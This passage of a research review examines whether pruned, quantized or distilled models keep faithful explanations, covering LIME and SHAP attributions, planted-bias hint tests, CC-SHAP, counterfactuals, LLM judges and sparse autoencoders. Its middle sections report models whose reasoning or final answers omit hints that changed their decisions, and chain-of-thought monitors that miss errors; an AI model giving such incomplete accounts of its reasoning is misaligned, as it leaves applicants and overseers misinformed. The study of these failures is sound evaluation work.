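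The eight datasets cover three kinds of task. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA consist of multiple-choice questions. TweetEval, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 involve classifying a tweet or film review as positive or negative. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and RTE involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. After each removal, the researchers ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on 200 inputs per dataset. The whole project took more than 6,000 GPU-hours.

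Removing eight layers lowered accuracy by 0.07 or less in 39 of the 40 model-dataset combinations. The exception was Qwen-3 4B on Rotten Tomatoes, which lost 0.128 with eight layers removed but was within 0.033 of its original accuracy with 12 removed. With 16 removed, several models were close to chance. Mistral, for example, scored 0.501 on the yes/no questions in BoolQ.

Stable accuracy can also mean that a model never did the task. Llama-2 scored 0.494 on SST-2, close to chance for a task with two possible answers, and 15 of its 16 pruned versions scored 0.491. Those 15 probably gave the same answer to every review, yet LIME's comprehensiveness for them still ranged from −0.012 to 0.271.

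The simplest comparison counts how many top-ranked words the original and pruned models share. Tropeano and colleagues did this for the top 5, 10 and 20 words. For Mistral on ARC Easy, the LIME lists were nearly identical after one layer was removed and shared fewer words as more layers were removed. Overlap also declined in most of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, although the paper's counts total 68 when grouped by model and 62 when grouped by task.

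### Did the attributions become less faithful?

The researchers conclude that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of the 80 combinations, including all 16 for Mistral and for each Qwen model, but only 8 of 16 for Llama-3. The result depends heavily on how many layers are removed. For example, Mistral's comprehensiveness on ARC Easy rose from 0.266 to 0.295 over the first 11 removals and fell below its starting value only at the thirteenth.

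Comprehensiveness and sufficiency should be read together. The table sorts the published LIME scores for the 40 model-dataset combinations by the direction each score moved, however small the change.

| Change from the original model | 8 layers removed | 16 layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness down, sufficiency up: less faithful on both | 11 | 6 |
| Comprehensiveness up, sufficiency down: more faithful on both | 8 | 0 |
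| Both down | 13 | 27 |
| Both up | 8 | 6 |
| Comprehensiveness down, sufficiency unchanged | 0 | 1 |

At eight layers, which is about as far as anyone would prune in practice, both scores show a loss of faithfulness in 11 cases and a gain in 8. This is a weaker result than 67 out of 80. Comprehensiveness still changed significantly in many cases, falling in 17 and rising in 10. Pruning clearly disturbs the attributions, but at this depth it is hard to predict whether they become more or less faithful.

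#### Lower confidence as an explanation

At 16 layers, both scores usually fall. Tropeano and colleagues suggest this is partly because pruned models are less confident, which shrinks both scores. They do not tabulate average confidence, but their calibration results let us check the idea.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers measured it using expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is 80 per cent confident in every prediction but right 70 per cent of the time has an ECE of 0.10. Pruning worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. The main exceptions were the Qwen models on sentiment tasks, which became better calibrated.

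ECE also limits how far the average confidence can be from accuracy:

|accuracy − average confidence| ≤ ECE

On TweetEval, which has three possible answers, the original Qwen-3 4B had an accuracy of 0.650 and an ECE of 0.296. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was about 0.95. With 16 layers removed, accuracy was 0.608 and ECE was 0.031, so average confidence was between 0.58 and 0.64. Confidence above the chance level of one in three therefore fell by a little over half. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.180 to 0.071 and sufficiency from 0.155 to 0.058, about 60 per cent each. Lower confidence accounts for nearly all of these drops, so there is little reason to think the attributions got worse.

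### Llama-3 on BoolQ

Lower confidence cannot explain the most striking result in the study, which came from removing a single attention layer from Llama-3.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | ECE | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Sufficiency, LIME | Comprehensiveness, Kernel SHAP | Sufficiency, Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.060 | 0.384 | 0.127 | 0.272 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.349 | 0.128 | 0.313 |
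| 2 | 0.820 | 0.057 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| 3 | 0.821 | 0.056 | 0.369 | 0.126 | 0.284 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.062 | 0.342 | 0.125 | 0.266 | 0.177 |
| 12 | 0.800 | 0.055 | 0.333 | 0.123 | 0.233 | 0.155 |

Comprehensiveness lost more than three quarters of its value while accuracy barely changed, then recovered almost completely two removals later. By the ECE limit, average confidence was at most 0.881 before the removal and at least 0.761 after it, so it fell by at most 0.12, while comprehensiveness fell by 0.296. If the 200 test inputs resemble the rest of the dataset, at least 0.17 of the drop in comprehensiveness must have come from the pruned model being more confident once its "important" words were gone. Sufficiency also rose sharply, whereas a general loss of confidence would have lowered it.

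Sampling noise is also an unlikely cause. The scores are averages over 200 inputs and three random seeds, and Kernel SHAP shows the same dip. The dip also appears on three other datasets. With one layer removed, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.237 to 0.176 on OpenBookQA, from 0.141 to 0.078 on RTE and from 0.200 to 0.165 on ARC Easy. After the third removal, it was at or above its original level on all three.

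The missing layer also can't have held something that good attributions need. The versions with three and four layers removed lack it too, yet the next two removals largely reversed the disruption caused by the first.

Two explanations remain. LIME and Kernel SHAP may have ranked the wrong words for this version of the model, or, as Tropeano and colleagues propose, pruning may mostly preserve the ranking of words while changing how much the model relies on them. A failure of the method seems more likely, because LIME gets its ranking by deleting words and running the pruned model itself. If the model had simply switched to other words, LIME should have found them, and comprehensiveness should have stayed high. The researchers used only three altered copies per token, or 450 for a 150-token passage, while Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in their timing tests. With so few copies, the ranking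 could easily go wrong if removing the layer made words interact more. Kernel SHAP used equally few, so its dip doesn't rule this out.

The other possible explanation is that the pruned model handles text with missing words differently. For example, it might answer "yes" with high confidence whenever a passage has many words missing. Both attribution methods and both faithfulness scores depend on deleting words, so this change would affect all of them, even if the model handled intact passages just as before.

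A fairly easy experiment would help to decide. Researchers could take the words that LIME ranked highest for the original model and delete them from the pruned model's input. If confidence fell as much as it did in the original, the pruned model would still depend on those words and LIME would have failed to identify them. If confidence hardly fell, they could repeat the test with natural replacement words instead of deleting the words, to see whether the gaps in the text caused the result.

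Until someone does this, a comprehensiveness of 0.088 is good evidence that the attribution is unreliable for that version of Llama-3, but not that the basis for the model's outputs has changed. This distinction matters less to a lender than it might seem, because the lender could not defend the attribution in either case. The lender would also learn nothing useful from testing the version with four layers removed if it deployed the version with only one removed.

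### Short answers and human judgement

These swings were most common on datasets with short answers. In 24 of 30 combinations on the sentiment sets, Tropeano and colleagues found that faithfulness fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. They never found this on the three multiple-choice sets, where each answer is a phrase. They think that noise averages out over a long answer, while a one-word answer depends on the probabilities of one or two tokens. The comparison can't separate answer length from the type of task, because all the long answers were in multiple-choice questions. Still, an assistant that answers "approve", "refer" or "decline" is more like the sentiment sets, where the swings were common.

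People would probably not notice any loss of faithfulness. The four annotators marked 23 texts per dataset, and the match between their choices and the LIME attributions declined only slightly as pruning removed more layers, mostly among the top 10 per cent of words. A loan officer who checks whether the highlighted words look sensible would therefore tend to approve the pruned model's explanations, whether or not they were faithful. However, the sample is small, and the annotators often disagreed with each other on most datasets, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of plausibility.

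All of these results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, tested with one prompt per task. Tropeano and colleagues did not test methods that prune individual weights, such as Wanda or SparseGPT, and they warn that such pruning may behave differently.

### Quantized text models

Very little published work compares SHAP or gradient-based word scores before and after quantizing a language model, even though quantization is far more common than layer removal. *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability* (Chung, Kim and Choi, 2025) cites two studies of explanations in quantized language models, one on self-explanations and the other on individual neurons. The neuron study, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), uses integrated gradients to count the neurons that matter most to a prediction, rather than to compare word scores.

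*TopoQuant* (2026) comes somewhat closer by comparing the attention weights of original and quantized models. The weights stayed similar from 8 bits down to about 5 and diverged quickly at 3 and 2. This suggests that mild quantization mostly preserves the flow of information between words, but attention weights are a poor guide to which words determine an answer.

The most direct evidence comes from *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, by Bogaert and Standaert of UCLouvain. Two equally accurate models are known to sometimes give different explanations because their training began from different random seeds. Bogaert and Standaert asked whether these differences shrink when training determines fewer bits of the model.

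They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model from the BERT family, to tell opinion pieces from news reports. They did this 200 times with different seeds and kept the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They then repeated the process with the pre-trained network frozen, training only a small classifier on top. Finally, they made 4-bit versions of both kinds of model without retraining. Average accuracy was between 0.951 and 0.967 in every group.

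Bogaert and Standaert used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each word. For each text, they measured how much a word's score varied from seed to seed, which they call noise, and how much the average scores varied from word to word, which they call signal.

Quantization had little effect on which words ranked highest on average. It did not reduce the noise between seeds and tended to increase it slightly, especially in the frozen models. Freezing greatly reduced the noise but also changed the explanations. On one short text about the police, frozen models gave more weight to "Policiers" and "Chargé", while fully trained ones gave more to the closing phrase "Selon les journalistes". The researchers do not recommend freezing as a cure because they think it mostly hides the instability. All the frozen models share one pre-trained network, and a network trained from a different seed might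 have produced different explanations.

This is mildly reassuring about 4-bit quantization. But the detailed results cover only one short and one long text, and they are averages over 100 models, so individual models' top words could have changed in ways that cancelled out. A lender needs to know whether quantization changes its one model's explanation of a particular letter. The study's comparison with retraining is still useful, because if a new seed changes the explanation more than quantization does, quantization is the smaller of the lender's problems.

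*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) has a workable procedure for telling real changes in attributions from sampling noise, though it rounds an input (people's ages) rather than a model's weights. It repeats SHAP on the unchanged case with new seeds, and counts a later change as real only if it is larger than 95 per cent of the differences that the seeds alone produce. Seed noise would pass this test about 5 per cent of the time. After rounding, 46 to 100 per cent of cases passed, although nearly all the predictions stayed the same.

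### Indirect evidence from image networks

Researchers have studied compression and attribution much more in image classifiers than in language models. In image classifiers, an attribution is a heatmap over the picture. Rabbi and colleagues, whose 8-bit results differed widely between networks, also tested 4 bits. The average correlation between the LIME heatmaps of the original and the 4-bit model was 0.984 for DenseNet161, 0.831 for VGG19, 0.556 for ResNet18 and 0.109 for EfficientNet-B0. As at 8 bits, faithfulness changed much less than agreement did.

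Chung and colleagues quantized three image networks to 4 bits layer by layer, starting from the input, and tracked how far the heatmaps drifted from the originals. Relevance propagation's heatmaps drifted less than those from integrated gradients or Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Errors in early layers changed the heatmaps most, even though errors in later layers were usually larger. The researchers therefore suggest keeping early layers at higher precision. But they always quantized those layers first, when the heatmaps were still intact. Starting from the output would show whether the layers' position or the order of quantization caused the larger effect.

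Pruning can even improve explanations. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) removed up to 70 per cent of the weights of a ResNet-18 and retrained it after each cut, which kept accuracy at about 84 per cent. Plain gradients were most faithful at 20 per cent pruning and integrated gradients at 50 to 70 per cent, so the results only partly fit the paper's summary that light pruning improves explanations and heavy pruning harms them. Heavy pruning did make the explanations less clear, as the heatmaps became noisier and the visual concepts inside the network began to mix parachutes with unrelated textures and text.

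Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues are more optimistic still in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*. They pruned networks that label every pixel of a scene or estimate its depth, and found that faithfulness was largely stable until about 90 per cent of the weights were gone. It fell earlier when they removed whole structures, but performance tended to fall as well, so they argue that nobody would deploy the affected models. Llama-3 on BoolQ is a counterexample, at least for language models. The results may differ partly because Demetriou and colleagues divide the output on a damaged image by the output on the intact one, which removes much of the effect of falling confidence, whereas comprehensiveness has no such correction.

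Czufarow and Babin (2026) tested distillation in *Transferring Visual Explanations* by training a ResNet-34 to imitate a ResNet-152 and measuring how much of each heatmap fell on the object in the picture. The result depended on how much weight training gave the teacher's probabilities relative to the correct labels. At a weight of 0.1, the student's coarse heatmaps scored slightly better than those of the same network trained without distillation. At 0.9, all four scores for the coarse heatmaps fell, one of them by 27 per cent. One score for fine detail was below the undistilled network's in every setting. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because if a network classifies a boat by the water around it, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water and score poorly.

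These image results should not be assumed to hold for language. Blurring a patch of a photograph usually leaves it recognisable, but deleting "never" from "never missed a payment" reverses the meaning. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a heatmap can shift slightly without changing its message, whereas moving the credit from "missed" to "six years" gives the applicant a different reason. The pruned ResNet-18 was also retrained, which gave it a chance to recover, but Tropeano and colleagues did not retrain their language models. Among the image networks, design mattered more than the number of bits. DenseNet161's heatmaps at 4 bits agreed better with those of its uncompressed version than ResNet18's did at 8 bits. Because results did not carry over between these two convolutional networks, they are unlikely to carry over to a transformer.

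## Can quantized models still explain their answers in words?

On average, quantized models explain their answers about as well as the originals do. If the lender asks its assistant why it declined a letter, quantizing the assistant to 8 or 4 bits usually makes the reply only slightly less faithful. But uncompressed models already leave out much of what influences their answers, and a few quantized versions did far worse than the average, sometimes while their accuracy improved.

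### How often do uncompressed models leave out what swayed them?

Researchers find out by planting an influence in the question. The planted-bias test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another answer, for example that a Stanford professor prefers option B.
3. If the model switches to B, assume that the hint caused the switch.
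4. Read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, often called its chain of thought, and check whether it mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 and found that hints changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent.

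*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions. Hints in the text changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint in 39.7 per cent of its changed answers and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 per cent. Model size explained almost none of the variation between models. Models mentioned the hint 35.5 per cent of the time when it was a supposed earlier answer of their own, and 79.4 per cent of the time when it was a stolen answer key.

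gpt-oss-120b came second, at 84.9 per cent. That figure describes its intermediate reasoning, though, which an applicant would not normally see. In a simpler keyword search, Young found the hint in 93 per cent of the model's reasoning and in none of its final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same pattern across 10,506 influenced cases. In 55.4 per cent the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. A lender using such a model would learn more from the reasoning than from the tidy justification at the end.

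All these percentages depend on how researchers word the hints and who decides what counts as a mention. Young found 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. A second way of classifying the same responses raised Qwen3.5-27B's figure from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself. They argue that a short text cannot list every influence, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In three small models, at least 80 per cent of influenced cases failed the planted-bias test. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer often changed, so the reasoning had mattered. They also sampled many explanations per question and calculated the chance that at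 least one of k mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the hint changed the answer, and c is how many of those mention the hint. If 2 of 20 samples mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention is 10 per cent with one sample and 45 per cent with five. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 90 per cent at 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, extra samples hardly helped.

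The objection is right about what the test proves, but it helps the lender very little. An applicant receives one explanation, and under Regulation B that explanation is inadequate if it omits a principal reason, whether one calls it unfaithful or incomplete.

### Do the written steps determine the answer?

A model can also write sensible reasoning that has no effect on its answer. To test for this, researchers put a mistake into one of the written steps, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer reflects the mistake.

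Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this test on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. The model's answer followed the mistake in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on exam questions and 40.9 per cent on harder reasoning tasks. On easy problems, the model apparently didn't need its own steps. The type of mistake mattered much less than the difficulty of the task.

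This helps to reconcile two results about size. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Brauner and colleagues, 2023) found that more capable models often relied less on their written reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) found the opposite with a puzzle in which the model tracks four letters as they swap boxes. The smallest Qwen3 models followed a mistake planted in their reasoning 16 to 18 per cent of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time. But no model could solve puzzles with four or more swaps without writing the steps. Larger models can do more of an ordinary task without writing it down, but they had to write the steps for this puzzle, and they were better at carrying the letters' positions from one step to the next. Sorting a two-sentence letter is probably closer to the ordinary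 tasks, so the assistant's written reasoning may have little influence on its verdict.

Xin also ran a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B. It followed the planted mistake 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.3 per cent for the original. Part of the drop came from the 4-bit model making more mistakes of its own. On problems where each model's own steps had been correct, the rates were 87.9 per cent for the 4-bit model and 91.2 per cent for the original. This is a small loss, measured on one model and one puzzle.

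Quantization can also change a model's written reasoning. According to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), quantized models differ most from their originals at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning may change direction. In up to 52 per cent of their failures, the quantized models had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. A loan officer reading such a trace might find a good argument for "refer" followed by a "decline" that it does not support.

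### CC-SHAP and the counterfactual check

Two other tests work without a planted hint. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced CC-SHAP, which compares the words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It uses Shapley values φ(j), calculated for every input token j, once for the answer and once for each token of the explanation. It converts them to shares and averages the shares over the T tokens of the explanation:

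r(j) = φ(j) / Σ |φ(i)|

c(j) = Σ r(j, t) / T

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the answer's shares and the explanation's, so it runs from −1 to 1. In an invented example, the sentence about missed payments, the sentence about employment and the postcode have shares of 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1 in the explanation. If their shares in the answer are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, CC-SHAP is 0.98. If the answer depends mainly on the postcode, with shares of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.7, CC-SHAP is 0.33.

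CC-SHAP detects which words influenced the explanation, but does not check what the explanation states. If the postcode swayed both the verdict and the wording of a sentence about missed payments, the score would be high even though the applicant was never told that the postcode mattered. Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP and the other tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness to a model's inner workings. The calculation is also slow, taking about four minutes per example even with only about two altered copies of the input for each input token.

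*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) proposed a simpler check for counterfactual examples. In its illustration, a model rejects a biology graduate for a senior programming job. The researchers ask it to edit the CV so that it would accept the candidate, and it changes the degree to computer science. They then show the model only the edited CV and ask for its decision. They do this in a new session because the earlier request might influence the decision in the old one. The counterfactual passes if the model now accepts the candidate. Researchers report the share of counterfactuals that pass as the flip rate.

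Madsen and colleagues check attributions written by the model in a similar way. They ask it to list the words it could not answer without, black out those words, and see whether it answers "unknown". They advise against trusting self-explanations in general because the results varied so much by model and task.

### What quantization changes

Wang and colleagues applied these tests to Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. They compared the originals with 28 quantized versions made with GPTQ, AWQ or bitsandbytes. The bitsandbytes library rounds most weights to 4 or 8 bits and keeps outliers at 16 bits. They did not test distilled students, which may have learned to explain by imitating a teacher's text.

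The models wrote step-by-step reasoning for three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (eSNLI), checking health claims (HealthFC) and answering common-sense questions (ECQA). They also wrote counterfactual examples for eSNLI, news articles and film reviews. The researchers assessed the reasoning by comparing it with explanations written by people and having a specialised model look for errors. For the counterfactuals, they measured flip rate, fluency and amount of editing.

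The average losses were small. Quality fell by up to 4.4 per cent, the faithfulness of the verbal explanations by 3.9 per cent and that of the counterfactuals by 1.5 per cent. Lower precision did not always produce worse explanations. On health claims, explanations from the 8-bit bitsandbytes version of Qwen2.5-7B were much less like the human ones than those from the original model, while the 4-bit version matched the original.

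More individual explanations changed than the averages suggest. In the planted-bias test, 8.5 per cent of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful after quantization and 4.7 per cent went the other way, so about one in eight changed.

#### The worst cases

The published results cover 28 versions and three datasets, giving 84 planted-bias comparisons. The score moved by less than 5 points in either direction in 70 of them and fell by 10 points or more in nine. The table shows some of the worst results, with the original model's score first.

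| Quantized version | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Planted-bias score (%) | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | eSNLI | 69.5 → 78.5 | 90.0 → 41.8 | 0.819 → 0.895 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit GPTQ | HealthFC | 45.1 → 36.6 | 94.3 → 49.4 | 0.804 → 0.900 |
| Llama3-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | HealthFC | 59.4 → 63.1 | 84.3 → 68.0 | 0.745 → 0.584 |
| Llama3-70B, 4-bit bitsandbytes | eSNLI | 60.5 → 62.4 | 87.0 → 83.4 | 0.741 → 0.278 |
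| Llama3-70B, 8-bit bitsandbytes | eSNLI | 60.5 → 38.4 | 87.0 → 77.0 | 0.741 → 0.628 |

Accuracy rose in three of the five rows, so a lender that checked only accuracy would have approved the quantized version in those cases. One faithfulness test would not have been enough either. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B failed the planted-bias test on all three datasets, with its score falling from 88.8 to 30.6 per cent on ECQA, but its CC-SHAP score improved on two of them. For the 4-bit Llama3-70B, the CC-SHAP score fell sharply while the planted-bias score hardly changed.

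The Qwen file is an official release, so a lender could easily have downloaded it. Over all 84 comparisons, the planted-bias score fell by an average of 3.4 points, but this file accounts for more than half of the total drop. Without it, the average drop is 1.6 points. The 8-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions of the same model did about as well as the original, which suggests that the problem lies in this file or how it was run rather than in 4-bit storage itself.

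Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less faithfulness when quantized, but whether their results support this depends on the test. Planted-bias scores fell by an average of 5.5 points for the three smaller models and 1.3 for the three larger ones, although the smaller models' average loss is only 2.0 without the 14B file. CC-SHAP scores fell more for the larger models, by an average of 0.09 compared with 0.01 for the smaller ones. On ECQA, CC-SHAP fell for every quantized version of the three largest models.

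### Does resisting a bias count as explaining well?

Young counted only the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Wang and colleagues use a different rule: an explanation fails only if the planted bias changed the answer and the explanation does not say so. A model that ignores the bias therefore passes without having explained anything. If s is the share of answers that the bias changed, and m the share of those whose explanation mentions it, then

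score = 1 − s · (1 − m)

If planted text changes a model's answers 10 per cent of the time and its explanations never mention that text, the model scores 90 per cent. A model whose answers change half the time also scores 90 per cent if its explanations mention the text in four out of five of those cases. In an extreme example, Parcalabescu and Frank found that GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, scored 99 to 100 per cent on three tasks because the planted text did not affect its answers.

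This changes how to read the fall from 90.0 to 41.8 per cent. The quantized model failed in 58.2 per cent of cases, so the bias must have changed at least that share of its answers. If the original model was equally easy to sway, it must have mentioned the bias in at least 83 per cent of the cases where the bias changed its answer. That seems unlikely, because Zaman and Srivastava's small models mentioned it in fewer than 20 per cent. Most probably, the model was never good at mentioning outside influence, and quantization made it far easier to sway.

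Suggestibility would still be a serious fault in a lending assistant, because a letter might contain the sentence "My adviser says I qualify." A lender could remove such sentences from letters or choose another version of the model, but a better prompt for explanations would do little. Reporting s and m separately would show which problem a model has.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a way to check whether tests of faithfulness work. The researchers edit one copy of a model to answer that the capital of France is Berlin, and another to answer London. Both copies should then deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, and the researchers know which explanation belongs to which copy. A good test should score "because Berlin is the capital" higher for the first copy than for the second. Quantizing both copies and repeating the comparison would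 show whether the planted-bias test and CC-SHAP still work at 4 bits.

### What does a changed answer prove?

A flip shows that the assistant reaches a different decision on the edited letter, but not which edits mattered or whether a smaller change would have been enough.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) compared models' counterfactuals, the edits they proposed to flip their own predictions, with the smallest edits that would have worked. They asked seven models to make predictions from a few numbers, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They recorded each model's prediction for every possible combination, so they knew the smallest edit that would flip it. The edits from OpenAI's o3 always flipped the prediction. On the house data, however, they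 overshot by an average of 42 per cent of the full range, and in 46 per cent of cases where o3 had to raise the price, it proposed the largest house possible.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the models usually changed too little. On a task about people's incomes, the average flip rate dropped from 97 to 36 per cent. A lender's assistant might tell an applicant that a clean record, a doubled salary and twenty years in the same job would have led to approval, which is true but useless. Or it might say that one fewer missed payment would have been enough, which could be false.

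*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models and found that each doubling in size raised the flip rate by about 12 percentage points. Prompting a model to name its key reasons before editing led to smaller edits that overlapped more with the words people had marked as relevant, but these edits flipped the answer less often, so the explanations looked better but were less faithful. Wang and colleagues used a prompt of this kind, so their flip rates may understate how often both the original and the quantized models can flip the answer.

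Their results also show why the flip rate should be reported with a measure of how much the text was edited. On news articles, 4-bit GPTQ raised Llama3-8B's flip rate from 48.8 to 65.2 per cent. But the unquantized model was already making about 1.5 token changes per token of the article, and the quantized one made 1.6. Both had in effect written a new article, which does not explain why they classified the old one as they did. On film reviews, all eight GPTQ versions of the Qwen models have an edit distance of exactly 1.00, compared with 0.21 to 0.47 for the unquantized models. Eight models are unlikely to have identical scores, so an error in generating or scoring these examples seems more probable.

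A lender can trim an oversized counterfactual without relying on the model's ability to predict its own answers. It can undo the edits one at a time, rerun the model on the letter after each, and keep only the edits needed to change the answer. It has to use the quantized model for this, because the original model's answer may change at a different point.

### Attributions that the model writes itself

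In an appendix, Wang and colleagues asked the models to list the important words in eSNLI examples, then checked the lists using the method Madsen and colleagues had proposed. The original models' lists passed only 36 to 62 per cent of the time. Four-bit GPTQ lowered the rate for all six models, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Four-bit AWQ changed it by less than 2 points in four models and raised it by 3 and 4 points in the other two.

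The test has a weakness like that of the planted-bias score. A model passes only if it answers "unknown" when the important words are missing, so a quantized model that only guesses more often would appear to give worse explanations. This may account for part of the loss under GPTQ. But the original models fail so often that a lender has little reason to use such lists at any precision when it could compute an attribution instead.

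### Human raters and model judges

Wang and colleagues also had 48 native English speakers rate explanations by three of the Qwen models for trustworthiness and coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for verbal explanations fell from 3.40 for the original models to 3.06 for the quantized versions. Wang and colleagues report a loss of up to 8.5 per cent, which matches this fall divided by the scale's four-point range. Calculated the same way, the published ratings for counterfactual examples fell by about 18 per cent, from 3.77 to 3.06. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that counterfactuals withstand quantization better, although the raters saw only 30 examples and may have been unsure what "trustworthy" means for a rewritten sentence.

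Ratings of a model's explanations can fall sharply without a change in faithfulness. After 4-bit GPTQ, the coherence rating of the 72-billion-parameter model's counterfactuals dropped from 4.30 to 2.61, while their flip rate on the same dataset stayed at 61 per cent. Tropeano and colleagues found the reverse with pruned attention layers, where plausibility was more stable than faithfulness.

Human raters are expensive, so the researchers tried three language models as judges. DeepSeek-R1 gave the verbal explanations of the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-7B full marks on both scales, while people gave them just under 3. None of the judges' ratings correlated significantly with the human ones. This is weaker evidence against the judges for verbal explanations, where the two highest correlations were about 0.5. The comparison covered only 12 model versions, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed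 about 0.58 to be significant. For counterfactuals, the correlations were weak or negative.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience with a more demanding task in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. A jury of three OpenAI models, given the correct answers, graded a reasoning model's analyses of software security flaws. The jury's grade matched the human grade in 42 per cent of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53 per cent. Two human reviewers agreed with each other moderately well, but the jury agreed only slightly with either of them. In one case, all three judges accepted a confident explanation of a memory error that both reviewers rejected because the error could not occur.

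## Do internal features found in the original survive quantization and pruning?

Nearly all the internal features found in an original model survive simple rounding to 8 bits, but only about half survive at 6 bits and few at 4. After pruning removes half the weights, many features remain usable if the pruning method took the model's activations into account, but switching these features off has less of the intended effect. These results come from models with at most 9 billion parameters.

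Developers use internal features to audit and steer models, and a court's expert might use one to check whether the lender's assistant relied on the missed payments. If they study the original model but the lender runs a compressed version, their findings may not apply to that version.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron rarely stands for one concept. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the same neuron might respond to both late payments and French verbs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to pull such mixtures apart. Its encoder turns the list of numbers x at one token into a much longer list h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from h:

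h = σ(W_E · x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D · h + b_D

Each entry of h is one feature's activation, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. The function σ sets low values to zero, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its activation. One published SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B turns 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features.

During training, the language model stays fixed and the SAE learns to minimise

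‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |h(j)|

The squared error measures how badly the SAE reconstructs x, the sum penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Other designs limit the number of active features through σ. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers read the texts that activate it most. If these all concern late or missed payments, they might label it "missed payments". They can then test the feature's effect on the model's decision by setting its activation to zero, decoding, and putting the result back into the model. If "decline" becomes less probable, the feature contributed to the decision.

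Compression can eliminate a weak feature activation while only reducing a strong one. As an invented example, suppose x has only two numbers and a feature's activation is max(0, 0.8·x₁ + 0.6·x₂ − 1). The activation is 1.2 when x is (2, 1) and 0.1 when x is (1, 0.5). If compression lowers x₁ by 0.2 and x₂ by 0.1, the first activation falls to 0.98 and the second to zero. The SAE then no longer detects the concept in the second case, although x has changed only slightly.

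### Reusing an SAE or training a new one

Researchers can look for the original's features in a compressed model in two ways. They can apply the original's SAE unchanged, which tests whether existing labels and findings carry over, or they can train a new SAE on the compressed model and see whether it finds the same features.

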